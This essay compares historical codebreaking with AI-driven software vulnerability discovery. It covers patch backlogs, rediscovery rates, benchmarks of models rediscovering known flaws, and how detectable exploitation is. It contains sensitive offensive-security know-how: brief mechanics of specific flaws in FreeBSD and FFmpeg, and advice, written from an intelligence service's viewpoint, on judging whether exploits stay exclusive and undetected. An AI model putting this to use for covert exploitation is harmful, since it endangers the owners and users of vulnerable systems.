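The value of the old messages depends on their content. A U-boat's position was useless within days, while an agent's name could matter for decades. A state that secretly broke a modern cipher could therefore lose access to new messages and still benefit for years from those it had stored, if it had recorded the right ones.

Patching a flaw stops further entry through it but doesn't remove intruders who are already inside. Suppose an intruder uses a flaw in a ministry's network gateway in January to install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return. After the administrator patches the gateway in March, the backdoor is still there, and the intruder still has any passwords they copied.

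In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher describes one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, which espionage groups install on network appliances. It routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups, and some intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder, they can no longer tell how it got in and may patch the wrong thing.

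Defenders can respond to an intruder by searching the network, rebuilding machines and changing passwords, but they cannot retrieve messages an adversary has already recorded. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and to look for signs that someone had already used them, according to Tenable.

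### When repair becomes the bottleneck

AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, but it has not cut the cost of every later step as much. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of producing candidate reports from the costs of checking them, preparing repairs, and reviewing and releasing those repairs. Their formula adds these costs and divides the total by the number of reports that prove genuine.

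In an invented example, a search produces 1,000 candidate weaknesses for $5,000 of computing. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one, which adds $100,000. Three hundred are genuine, and each takes ten hours to repair, review and release, which adds $300,000. Each fix therefore costs $1,350, and would still cost about $1,333 if the computing were free. More engineers, or AI that can do their work reliably, would make a real difference.

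The backlog in open-source software fits this account. Naveen Krishnan wrote in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026) in April that developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. That was nine days after Anthropic announced the model, so the figure is weak evidence of how well maintainers cope. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported to maintainers. There is a second backlog at the organizations that have to install the patches. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026), the security company Qualys studied more than 10,000 organizations over four years and found that the number of repairs had grown 6.5-fold, but attackers had still pulled further ahead.

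Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that the capacity to repair flaws isn't fixed. Mozilla handled the large number of Firefox flaws in April because it had the staff, testing tools and a working release system. AI can also draft patches and tests. Repair is hardest for volunteer projects and for organizations that can't easily take their systems offline. Limited repair capacity also matters less than the total number of flaws suggests, because attackers are known to use only a small fraction of published flaws. Under CISA's June order, agencies must concentrate on the dangerous ones and can leave the rest for later. According to Inside Privacy, the deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, depending partly on whether the machine is open to the internet and whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers have already exploited.

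That is a sensible way to ration effort against known attackers, but it favors anyone with a secret exploit. A flaw that a state has exploited without getting caught isn't on the list, so its patch may go into a slower group. The order's other criteria reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If a maintainer has a backlog of 200 reports, a hidden exploit may also keep working for months after somebody else has reported the flaw it uses.

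### Old, unsupported and industrial equipment

Industrial operators are the usual example of slow patching. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organizations patched their industrial control systems monthly or more often. The survey was by TXOne Networks, which sells security products for such systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*, it covered 150 senior executives in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, most of whom said they installed patches quarterly or less often. TXOne Networks' *OT Patch Management Playbook* (2024) gives some reasons. The equipment often runs for more than a decade, operators put continuous production first, and some machines rely on operating systems that no longer receive patches.

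In the newer edition, TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), 90% of 200 executives said that they patched frequently or very frequently. This doesn't mean that the rate rose from 15% to 90%, since respondents could each interpret "frequently" in their own way. A separate survey by the security company Kaspersky, reported in Thailand4's *Kaspersky study*, found that 31.4% of industrial firms patched monthly and 46.9% every few months. A reasonable estimate is that between a sixth and a third of firms patch at least monthly, though all of these surveys come from companies with something to sell.

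Coverage is probably the more useful measure. TXOne Networks' *From Visibility to Action* reports that only 24% of the executives in the 2026 survey said updates reached more than 90% of their equipment. Another 57% put coverage above 70%, and the remaining 19% put it at 50% or more. An attacker needs only one machine that the updates miss. In the same survey, 88% of organizations were keeping old equipment and protecting it by other means, such as putting it on a separate network or filtering the traffic that reaches it. A filter for a particular attack works only once somebody knows about that attack, but a separate network can also stop an attacker who is exploiting a secret flaw.

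Attackers still try to exploit old flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *How Legacy CVEs Continue to Shape OT Security* examined alerts set off by known exploits in industrial networks. Flaws between 6 and 10 years old accounted for 48% of the alerts, and flaws between 16 and 20 years old accounted for 15%. An alert records an attempt, which may have failed, but few attackers would keep trying exploits that never worked.

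Implanted medical devices and nuclear reactors can be patched, but doing so is slow and expensive. In 2017 US regulators approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, which patients received at a clinic, and reactors shut down regularly for refueling. Krishnan's claim that nobody can push an update to an implanted device or halt a reactor for a patch is therefore too strong. Still, an attacker may have a year or more to use a publicly known flaw in such equipment. The claim that flaws are patchable fails completely only where the maker has stopped producing patches.

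That is common at the edge of networks, where routers, firewalls and gateways connect an organization to the internet. American and British agencies warned in a fact sheet on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, that state-backed intruders use these unsupported devices to get into networks and stay there. CISA has ordered federal agencies to remove devices already past their support dates from their networks within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Closing a flaw in these machines means buying new hardware, installing it and retiring the old, much as it would for a cipher machine. Until that happens, an AI system that finds new flaws in an abandoned router gives the system's owner a way in that no patch will close.

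## Estimate whether a rival will find the same weakness

An organization that holds a secret flaw in an abandoned router doesn't have to worry about a patch, but someone else may independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. A security researcher who finds it will usually report it, but a rival intelligence service will probably keep it secret and use it too, perhaps against the first holder's own government. The first holder then still has its access, but it has lost its advantage over that rival and may not know it.

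### The two 2017 studies

Before AI models could reliably find flaws, two American teams tried to measure how often someone else finds the same one. Ablon and Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). A private group of developers had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016, and the researchers thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. For each flaw, they looked for signs that someone else had since made it public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

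Those figures seem to conflict. A stock that lost 5.7% of its flaws every year would take almost five years to lose a quarter of them, not 18 months. Much of the gap probably arises because Ablon and Bogart's annual rate is the median share of the stock that died in each one-year period. A median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were, and the years varied a lot. Their 90-day rate of 0.87% has the same problem, because flaws that die in bursts leave many short periods with few deaths or none. The 18-month figure comes from the lifetimes of 127 individual exploits, which Ablon and Bogart followed from the day of discovery. Outsiders who found one of the group's flaws often did so within its first year. A service estimating how long a new exploit will last should therefore take the 18-month figure seriously, and not assume that it will lose only 5.7% of its flaws each year.

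Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' bug records instead. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it to the maker. In the revised version of their paper, 340 of 2,679 flaws (12.7%) met that test. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity. The rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

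Only 2 of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a recorded second finder, but OpenSSL's records were patchy. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL's code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher, so the count leaves out this rediscovery.

*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) gives a higher estimate, that 15% to 20% of flaws are found at least twice within a year. The revised figures replace this estimate because the article summarizes the first version of the paper, which mistakenly counted duplicates that Google's own testing system generated automatically.

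The RAND team (Ablon and Bogart) and the bug-record team (Herr and colleagues) counted different events over different periods. Suppose a researcher reports a Chrome flaw to Google on March 1, and Google releases a patch on April 15. Herr and colleagues would count a second researcher's report on March 20 as a rediscovery. They would not count a third researcher who would have found the flaw in June, because the patch would already have removed it. They could see duplicates only between the first report and the patch, and more than 60% of those for Chrome and Android arrived within a month. Ablon and Bogart could follow a secret flaw for years, but they counted a second finder only if that finder made the flaw public.

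The two studies also covered different kinds of flaws. Many bug hunters look for rewards in the same popular programs, so they often find the same flaws. The developers in the RAND study wanted flaws they could turn into working exploits. About 60% of those flaws were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, whose code outsiders can't read, while the bug-record study covered only open-source software.

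The RAND rate suits someone who holds a stock of exploits and wants to know how many will become public. The bug-record rate is more useful to a software maker deciding how fast to patch, since it estimates the chance that someone else already knows about a reported flaw. An intelligence analyst would most like to know the chance that a particular rival has found the same flaw and kept it secret. Neither study can estimate this, because neither has any record of secret discoveries. The true rediscovery rate for the flaws they examined must therefore be at least as high as the rates they report, and may be much higher.

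Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of direct evidence about a state's stock of flaws. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA that relied on five serious flaws. Someone else had already used one of the five in attacks, and the vendor had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but nobody outside the agency knows how those five compared with the rest of its stock.

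### Duplicate reports in 2026

Thousands of people can now search the same code with the same AI model, which should make rediscovery more common. Bagnall, the Samba developer, wrote in May 2026 that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once, while the invalid reports did not repeat. We would expect this if the models' mistakes are mostly random but anyone searching the code can find the real flaws.

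Bagnall was replying to Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat. Lang had seen several independent groups use language models to find and report the same flaw during its embargo, when the finder and the developers agree to keep it secret while they prepare a fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, added that different groups were reporting the same flaws to the kernel's developers within the few days it took to merge a fix.

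In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained publicly that duplicate reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable," according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He warned anyone who found a bug with AI that somebody else had probably found it too. GamingOnLinux (2026) printed more of his note, where he said the project's new documentation would treat such bugs as "pretty much by definition not secret," so the developers would discuss them in public from the start.

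In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Anyone keeping the flaw secret would have had at least three competitors, and at least one person outside the embargo apparently knew enough to attempt an attack.

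These reports are strong evidence that rediscovery has become faster in popular open-source projects, but weaker evidence of how much more common it has become. Samba's rate of a third is much higher than the 12.7% of 2017, but the earlier figure covered almost only serious flaws, and minor ones are more often found by more than one person. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programs, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity classes. A project that counted flaws of every severity in 2017 might already have had a rate not far below Samba's. The kernel developers' experience is more striking, because a few days leave very little time for a second person to find the same flaw.

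The people who send these reports also mostly use models that anyone can buy or download. A government with a better private model could know of flaws that none of these people can find, and those flaws would never appear among the duplicate reports.

We also can't tell from a duplicate rate how long the remaining flaws will stay exclusive. Suppose a project takes a month to fix each flaw, and a third of its flaws get a second report in that time. If every flaw had the same chance of rediscovery each month, two-thirds would still be exclusive after one month, four-ninths after two, and fewer than 1% after a year. Suppose instead that a third of the flaws are easy and all get found again in the first month, while the rest are hard and have only a 2% chance of rediscovery in each later month. The duplicate rate in the first month would be the same, but 53% of the flaws would still be exclusive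 after a year. To tell which case applies, we need to know whether flaws differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

### Cheap models and AISLE's flaws

One way to estimate whether a rival will find the same weakness is to test many models on the same known flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws. It tested whether much cheaper models could rediscover 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, curl and several web applications.

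They chose ten models. Five were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and five were the small, inexpensive versions that OpenAI and Google sell. For each flaw, a model received the old, vulnerable code and the names of one to seven files to examine, but not the patch or a description of the flaw. Each model had four runs and could report up to five problems in each. Further AI reviews discarded the weak reports, and a stronger model then compared the rest with the known answer. A report counted only if it identified the same piece of code, underlying mistake, method of attack and harm.

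The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, found 62. On average, a single run found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Running different models was more cost-effective than rerunning one. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four runs cost $128. All ten models together found 85 flaws across all runs.

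A rival therefore doesn't need the same model to find the same flaw. Once it knows which files to search, it doesn't need a large budget either.

The flaws differed greatly in difficulty. When the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on how the code worked, every model found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Without the briefing, every model found the same 22 and missed the same 16. Of the 21 easy flaws, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, the languages of the web applications. Nine of the 11 hardest were in C, the language of OpenSSL, curl and most operating systems. The middle-ranking model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws, 63% of the PHP flaws and 31% of the C flaws.

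Simecek and colleagues suggest a reason. In a web application, a single file often shows both where a stranger's input arrives and where the program should have checked it. The flaw might be a database query that includes whatever the visitor typed. In the C projects, a flaw often depends on values built up over many earlier steps, so the code needed to confirm it may be in a file the model isn't reading. Every model missed a flaw in how curl tracks whether it has checked a website's certificate.

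All of this comes from a company testing models on flaws that its own AI product had found, so the set contains none that are beyond AI's reach. The flaws were also public by the time of the test, and some of the models may have read about them in training. Both points would make the models look more capable than a rival's model would be when searching for a flaw that is still secret.

### The test with flaws from Mythos Preview

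A smaller test had a much lower success rate. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) took six flaws that Anthropic had publicly credited to Claude Mythos Preview, or that they could link to it with high confidence. Three were in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, and the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux had one each. They gave three models the right file or files and let each model try to find each flaw three times. Six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of those, a model labeled Claude Opus 4.7 made one, and Kimi K2 made none.

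The easiest of the six flaws to find was in FreeBSD's code for authenticating requests from other computers. The code sets aside 128 bytes of memory and copies in a credential whose length the sender chooses, so a long enough credential overflows the space. The buffer and the copy that overflows it are both visible in the same part of the file. GPT-5.5 found the flaw in all three attempts.

No model found the flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. The decoder divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table of the numbers, in which 65,535 means "empty." A specially made video can contain so many slices that a real one gets the number 65,535. Safety checks elsewhere in the decoder then treat that slice as if it weren't there, and the program can write outside its own memory. No single line looks dangerous, so a reader has to know what 65,535 means in the table,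 notice that the counter can reach it, and work out what other code will do when that happens.

The Linux flaw was also too hard for all three models, although its file had only 518 lines. The flaw let a program move waiting tasks between two locks whose settings didn't match, and the damage occurred deeper in the kernel. The models usually settled early on other suspicious code in the right file and submitted that instead.

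### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the 68% success rate in one test and the 11% in the other comes from how each team counted. Simecek and colleagues gave a model credit for a flaw if any of its four runs found it, while David and Gervais counted every attempt separately. If we count David and Gervais's results by flaw, GPT-5.5 found two of the six (33%), or three (50%) if we include one that it reported while looking for a different flaw in the same file. The AISLE test is a fair comparison only for its C flaws, of which the middle-ranking model found 31% and the best found 62%. Six flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but on this basis the two tests roughly agree.

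The remaining differences also favor AISLE's models. They could report several problems in each run, while each search in the other test ended with one submission. They were usually given shorter files. The median was 911 lines per task, while five of the six Mythos-linked tasks had more than 2,800.

Two of David and Gervais's models may also be older than they appear. The methods section lists the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 as "claude-opus-4-20250514," which looks like the original Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. Kimi K2's identifier ends in "0711-preview," which suggests a preview from July 2025. If the identifiers are right, two of the three models were already about a year old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their single success in 36 attempts is then weak evidence of what a rival could do in 2026, which leaves GPT-5.5's results as the useful part of this test.

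Even those are now dated. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered nearly 90% of the publicly known flaws in the November test. A rival with a model that good should do better than GPT-5.5 did, and much better than AISLE's cheap models.

Both teams, however, made the task easier by giving the models the right files, which a rival would have to find among thousands. Mozilla's file-by-file search shows that anyone with enough computing power can get around this by searching a whole program the same way. The harder part is checking the reports afterward. The three models in David and Gervais's test submitted 53 candidate flaws to get their six matches, even though every file they saw contained a real flaw. A search through all of FFmpeg would produce many more candidates from files with nothing to find. A rival with good automated checking could manage that, but one without it might have the flaw on its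 list and not recognize it.

### Rediscovery in cryptology

Codebreakers have kept some discoveries to themselves for much longer than the few days it now takes to get a duplicate report of a Linux kernel flaw. The best-known case is differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers that work on blocks of data. The attacker gets the cipher's output for many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks at how the outputs differ. Some differences appear more often than they would in a perfect cipher, where there would be no pattern, and these help the attacker work out parts of the key.

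IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were developing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). They chose the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, they did not explain why, because explaining would have revealed the method and weakened the American lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, found the method independently and published it in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that IBM had discovered it earlier.

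The secret had therefore lasted about 16 years. It was valuable because designers elsewhere did not know what they had to defend against. FEAL, a Japanese cipher released in 1987, turned out to be highly vulnerable to the method. By contrast, Biham and Shamir's attack on the full version of DES needed about 140 trillion chosen blocks of text, far too many to be practical.

Public-key cryptography stayed secret for less time. It lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially Williamson's method in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a version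 of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ's lead lasted two years for Williamson's method and four for Cocks's.

When the American researchers published, they did not know that GCHQ had done the work first, and GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997, two decades later. This precedent is helpful for thinking about flaws because a government that finds a new way into a rival's system can't tell whether another government found it first and stayed silent.

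We shouldn't use the average of these gaps (16, four and two years) to estimate how long a cryptographic secret normally lasts, because we only know about cases where someone eventually published the same idea. If a government made a discovery in 1975 that nobody has matched, it would still be secret and missing from the list. Public-key cryptography was also a new way to protect messages, not a weakness in a cipher. It shows how quickly outsiders can repeat a secret idea, but not how long a government could use a secret weakness to read their messages.

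The number of people searching probably explains much of the contrast with AI. Very few people outside governments seriously researched ciphers in the early 1970s. Far more people look for software flaws today, and AI is quickly increasing their number. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders named in CVE entries between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. About 70% of the credits went to people or organizations that had never received one. Fewer than half of the entries name a finder, so the real numbers are higher.

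People searching for flaws also work less independently than they used to. Biham and Shamir had to work out differential cryptanalysis for themselves, but if a company releases a model that can recognize a certain kind of subtle flaw, everyone who uses the model gains that ability on the same day. A flaw might stay secret for five years, then be found by others within a week of such a release. A steady annual rate, like the one from RAND, describes that risk poorly.

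### Which flaws are likely to stay exclusive

A flaw is unlikely to stay known to only one party for long if it is in popular open-source software, belongs to a familiar type and is visible within one file. A missing permission check in a web application is an example. Several people will probably run a public model over that code each month, and most of the models will find the flaw. Anyone who knows of such a flaw should assume that others know of it too, or soon will.

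Flaws that depend on how distant parts of a program work together should stay undiscovered longer. The decoder flaw in FFmpeg was like this, and so were many of the C flaws that AISLE's cheap models missed. Flaws that arise only when two separate products interact should be even harder to find, because someone has to search both products together and understand what each requires from the other. Neither test included such a flaw, so this is an inference from the trouble the models had finding flaws within single programs.

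When an exploit chains several flaws, a rival is less likely to find the same combination than to find any one of the flaws. But a researcher who finds and reports just one flaw can still break the chain, so the exploit may stay exclusive until it stops working.

Closed-source software should also be harder for a rival to search, since outsiders usually have only the compiled program and sometimes can't get even that. But there is little evidence that exploits for it last longer. Ablon and Bogart found no reliable difference between the lifetimes of exploits for open and closed source software. The type of flaw and the operating system didn't predict an exploit's lifetime either. Their sample was small enough to hide a real effect, though. Both of the AI tests supplied source code, so they don't show whether closed-source software is harder to search.

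The maker of a closed-source program is much better placed than any rival to find its flaws, because it has the source code and can search it with AI. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of flaws software makers and projects disclosed in their own products rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number disclosed by outside researchers and bug-reporting programs rose 1.6-fold. Before then, outsiders' disclosures had been growing faster since 2022. Microsoft may therefore be more likely than a foreign intelligence service to find a flaw in Windows that someone else is keeping secret.

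If experts had looked at a piece of code for 15 years without noticing a flaw, whoever found it could once reasonably hope that others would keep missing it. That reasoning no longer works well. In code that Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old between 6 and 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase reflected a rise in reports of every kind, but old flaws also made up a larger share of the total.

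Besides judging from these traits, a holder can give the vulnerable code to the models that everyone else has and see how many find the flaw. A fair test would use several models and many runs of each, because AISLE's results show that one run of one model is not enough. If the models find the flaw quickly, the holder should assume that others have found it too. If they all miss it, the flaw is probably exclusive for now, but the holder will have to repeat the test whenever a better model comes out.

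An analyst can estimate which software flaws a rival might know about by using public models to search the software that the analyst's own government uses. The rival could easily have already found any flaw that those models can find.

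## Ask whether the target can see the weakness being used

A service that exploits a flaw nobody else has found can lose its advantage, because the target may notice the attack. Codebreakers who only listened to radio messages ran almost no such risk.

### What listening and breaking in leave behind

British listening stations copied German radio messages. A U-boat's transmitter worked the same whether or not the British were listening, so nothing on board could reveal the interception. This is passive interception, which means copying signals in transit without sending anything to the target's equipment or changing it. Intelligence services can do the same today with satellite links and undersea cables. Tapping a cable requires access to the cable or to the company that runs it, and someone might find the tap, but it leaves no record on the computers at either end.

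An exploit has to reach the target's machine as input, such as a web page, a message or a network request. Suppose an intelligence service attacks a ministry's mail server. The request carrying the exploit passes through the ministry's firewall, which may log it. If the exploit fails, the server may crash and save a report of what it was doing. If the exploit works, the server runs code it doesn't normally run, and the intruder may leave files on its disk. A backdoor has to communicate with the intruder from time to time. Copying out a mailbox sends a lot of data to an address the ministry may never have contacted.

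These are only possible clues, since somebody has to record them and then look. But an intruder gives defenders many chances, and a small risk at each step adds up quickly over a long campaign. A complete attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, for example, takes 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 2% chance of noticing each step, they would notice 48% of complete attacks, and would almost certainly notice at least one of any ten. The 2% is invented, and real chances aren't independent, because every step may go unnoticed on a network that nobody watches.

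Defenders can also search old records. Once someone publishes the signs of an attack, an administrator can check logs from six months earlier for them. Germany could not have done this with Enigma. Even if its navy had become certain in 1943 that Britain was reading its messages, German radios would have held no evidence of which messages Britain had intercepted.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

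Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used old records to find attacks that had gone unnoticed at the time. From February 2008, the antivirus company Symantec collected reports of the program files that 11 million customers' computers downloaded, including files nobody yet suspected. Bilge and Dumitras searched the older reports for malicious files that Symantec had since learned to recognize as exploiting published flaws in Windows and Windows software. If a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, somebody had been using a zero-day.

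They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Attacks had begun an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of about eight months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. For 11 of the 18, they found no earlier public report of the flaw being used as a zero-day. Most of the attacks were small, and eight of the flaws turned up in attacks on three or fewer of the 11 million computers.

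Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds. The two earliest attacks in their data, one of which is the 30-month case, date from February 5 and 13, 2008. The records begin at about that time, so both attacks may have started earlier.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside an organization before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before, in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. The figure covers intruders who got in with stolen passwords as well as those who used exploits. It is a poor guide to espionage because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

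The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got remote IT jobs under false pretenses. Cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor averaged 393 days. An analyst who suspects that a rival state has a hidden AI lead should therefore expect each intrusion to last months to a year or more, and longer if nobody has found it. That is enough time to steal a great deal, but much less than the five years for which Britain read German air force messages.

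Someone other than the victim may also notice the intrusion. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, organizations found 52% of the intrusions themselves, outsiders told them about 34%, and the attackers revealed the other 14%. An intruder who has fooled a ministry's own staff may still be using a server that a security company is watching because of an attack on someone else.

### How Kaspersky found Operation Triangulation

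In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky found a secret campaign against iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers sent exploits through Apple's iMessage that worked without the phone's owner tapping anything. According to Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation*, the malicious software ran with the highest privileges and gained complete control of the phone and its data.

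Kaspersky's staff could not see any of this on the phones, because Apple doesn't let outsiders inspect a running iPhone's internal workings. They noticed it because they were monitoring the company's Wi-Fi network reserved for mobile devices and saw suspicious traffic from several iPhones. They then backed up the phones, searched the backups with a forensic tool and found traces of the attack, as they explained in a post reproduced in GIXtools' *Operation Triangulation* (2023). Kaspersky (2023) said the attackers had targeted the phones of dozens of employees.

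This case supports both sides of the argument. The attackers had excellent exploits and the target device was very hard to inspect, but the stolen data still had to leave over somebody's network, where it could be seen. Yet the campaign had been running since at least 2019, according to Security Affairs' *Operation Triangulation*, so it went undetected for about four years. Employees of a company that sells network monitoring finally noticed it while using the company's own product. Most owners of an infected iPhone would have had no such help.

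### Why counts of detected attacks can't reveal the undetected share

Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The average rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), so the eight-month total roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploitation of all kinds came from flaws that were already public, which attackers may now be turning into exploits faster with AI.

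The counts include only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. Google's count of 90 for 2025 would be nearly all the zero-days attackers used that year if they used 100, but only 9% if they used 1,000. The rise in 2026 could come from more attacks, better detection or both.

Google's researchers have the same difficulty with their own figures. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, much less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack and attackers have become better at hiding, but the count can't separate the two effects. They also attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking. The spyware companies may have used more, but they also have many customers attacking many people, which gives researchers more opportunities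 to catch them.

No single observer sees most of the flaws that attackers are exploiting. VulnCheck puts real vulnerable machines online as sensors to attract attackers. These recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws that Garrity counted in the first half of 2026. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report at least one of the 495, and the source with the most first reports had only 70.

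One might try to estimate the number of missing attacks by comparing two lists, as biologists do when they count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If they marked 18 fish and 7 of the 31 in the second catch have marks, then the 18 were probably about 7/31 of all the fish, which puts the total at about 80.

Those numbers come from Bilge and Dumitras. Their method found 18 zero-days, Symantec's analysts had reported 31 over the same years, and seven were on both lists. The two lists together contain 42 flaws, so an estimated total of 80 would mean that both had missed 38, or nearly half. (The yearly figures that Bilge and Dumitras give for the analysts' list add up to 43, not 31. Using 43 raises the estimated total to about 111 but still leaves about half of it missing.)

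But the calculation works only if every fish is about equally easy to catch. Both lists came from Symantec, and both could include only flaws that somebody had discovered and disclosed. A flaw that a state had used for ten years without anyone else learning of it could not have been on either list. The estimate of 80 therefore covers only the kinds of attacks Symantec could have caught, and not a careful state's best operations, which matter most for judging a hidden lead.

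### Heartbleed, an attack the server didn't log

Some exploits leave much less evidence than the attack on the ministry's mail server. The best-known example is Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. An attacker could send one short request and get the stolen data in the server's ordinary reply, without running code on the server or leaving a file there.

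In *Heartbleed*, Stevens (2014) tested what traces the attack left. He ran Apache, a common web server program, with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, sent it one malicious request and recorded the network traffic. The request appeared in the recording but not in Apache's log. Apache logs requests for web pages, but this request was a "heartbeat," a message that one computer sends to check that a connection still works, and OpenSSL answered it without involving Apache.

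Daniel Wesemann ran into this problem when he investigated a community college's server, which had been unprotected for about 36 hours after the flaw became public. The server's log was useless, he writes in *Finding the bleeders* (2014), so he and his colleagues decided to compare it with the firewall's log. A connection in the firewall's log with no matching page request in the server's log is worth investigating.

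Several researchers later searched old traffic recordings for signs that anyone had used Heartbleed before its disclosure on April 7, 2014. They found none, but the recordings had large gaps. According to Threatpost, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had complete traffic for February and March of both 2012 and 2013, and for January 23 to April 30, 2014. The vulnerable version of OpenSSL came out on March 14, 2012, so the laboratory's recordings cover about five of the nearly 25 months in which a secret attack was possible, and they could reveal only attacks on that laboratory.

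Two other organizations thought they had found earlier attacks in their own logs. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, concluded that one was possibly a false alarm, because a security firm's harmless scan could have produced the same pattern. It found the other "much more troubling." It is still unknown whether a government secretly used Heartbleed.

So exploitation can be almost as hard to detect as passive interception, at least if the target keeps only ordinary logs. An attacker who stole a private key through Heartbleed could even go on to intercept traffic passively, without contacting the server again. But Heartbleed was unusual because it gave out data in response to a single request, while most espionage requires control of a machine, which takes more steps. Even exploiting Heartbleed meant sending a distinctive message across the network, which anyone who had recorded the traffic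 could find later.

### When codebreakers had to act

Codebreaking wasn't always passive either. The Royal Navy seized two German weather ships in 1941, the *München* and the *Lauenburg*, for their Enigma key lists. In what Bletchley Park called "gardening," the Royal Air Force laid mines in particular places so that the German navy would send warnings about them. The codebreakers knew where the mines were, so they could guess part of each warning and use it as a crib.

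Germany could see these actions, just as a ministry can see a crashed server. Its navy knew that the ships had disappeared and that there were new mines in the water. But ships disappear and aircraft lay mines in any naval war, so neither event pointed clearly to codebreaking. One success could also support a great deal of silent work afterward. A captured list of daily keys let Bletchley Park read messages until the list ran out, without touching another German ship. An intruder in a computer network usually has to stay in contact with it to keep collecting new information. (Acting on the decrypted messages could also have exposed the secret, and Britain used cover stories to reduce that risk.)

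Crypto AG's operation was active in a different way, because its rigged machines sat in customers' own embassies and ministries. Italy, Egypt and Syria found weaknesses by examining theirs. But an expert who found a weakness could not tell from the machine whether anyone had read its messages, because the NSA intercepted them outside the machine and left no trace on it.

A better test for telling codebreaking from hacking is therefore how often the attacker has to make contact with the target and whether the target has an innocent explanation for what it sees, not just whether there is contact. By both measures, Ultra was much safer to use than most software exploits.

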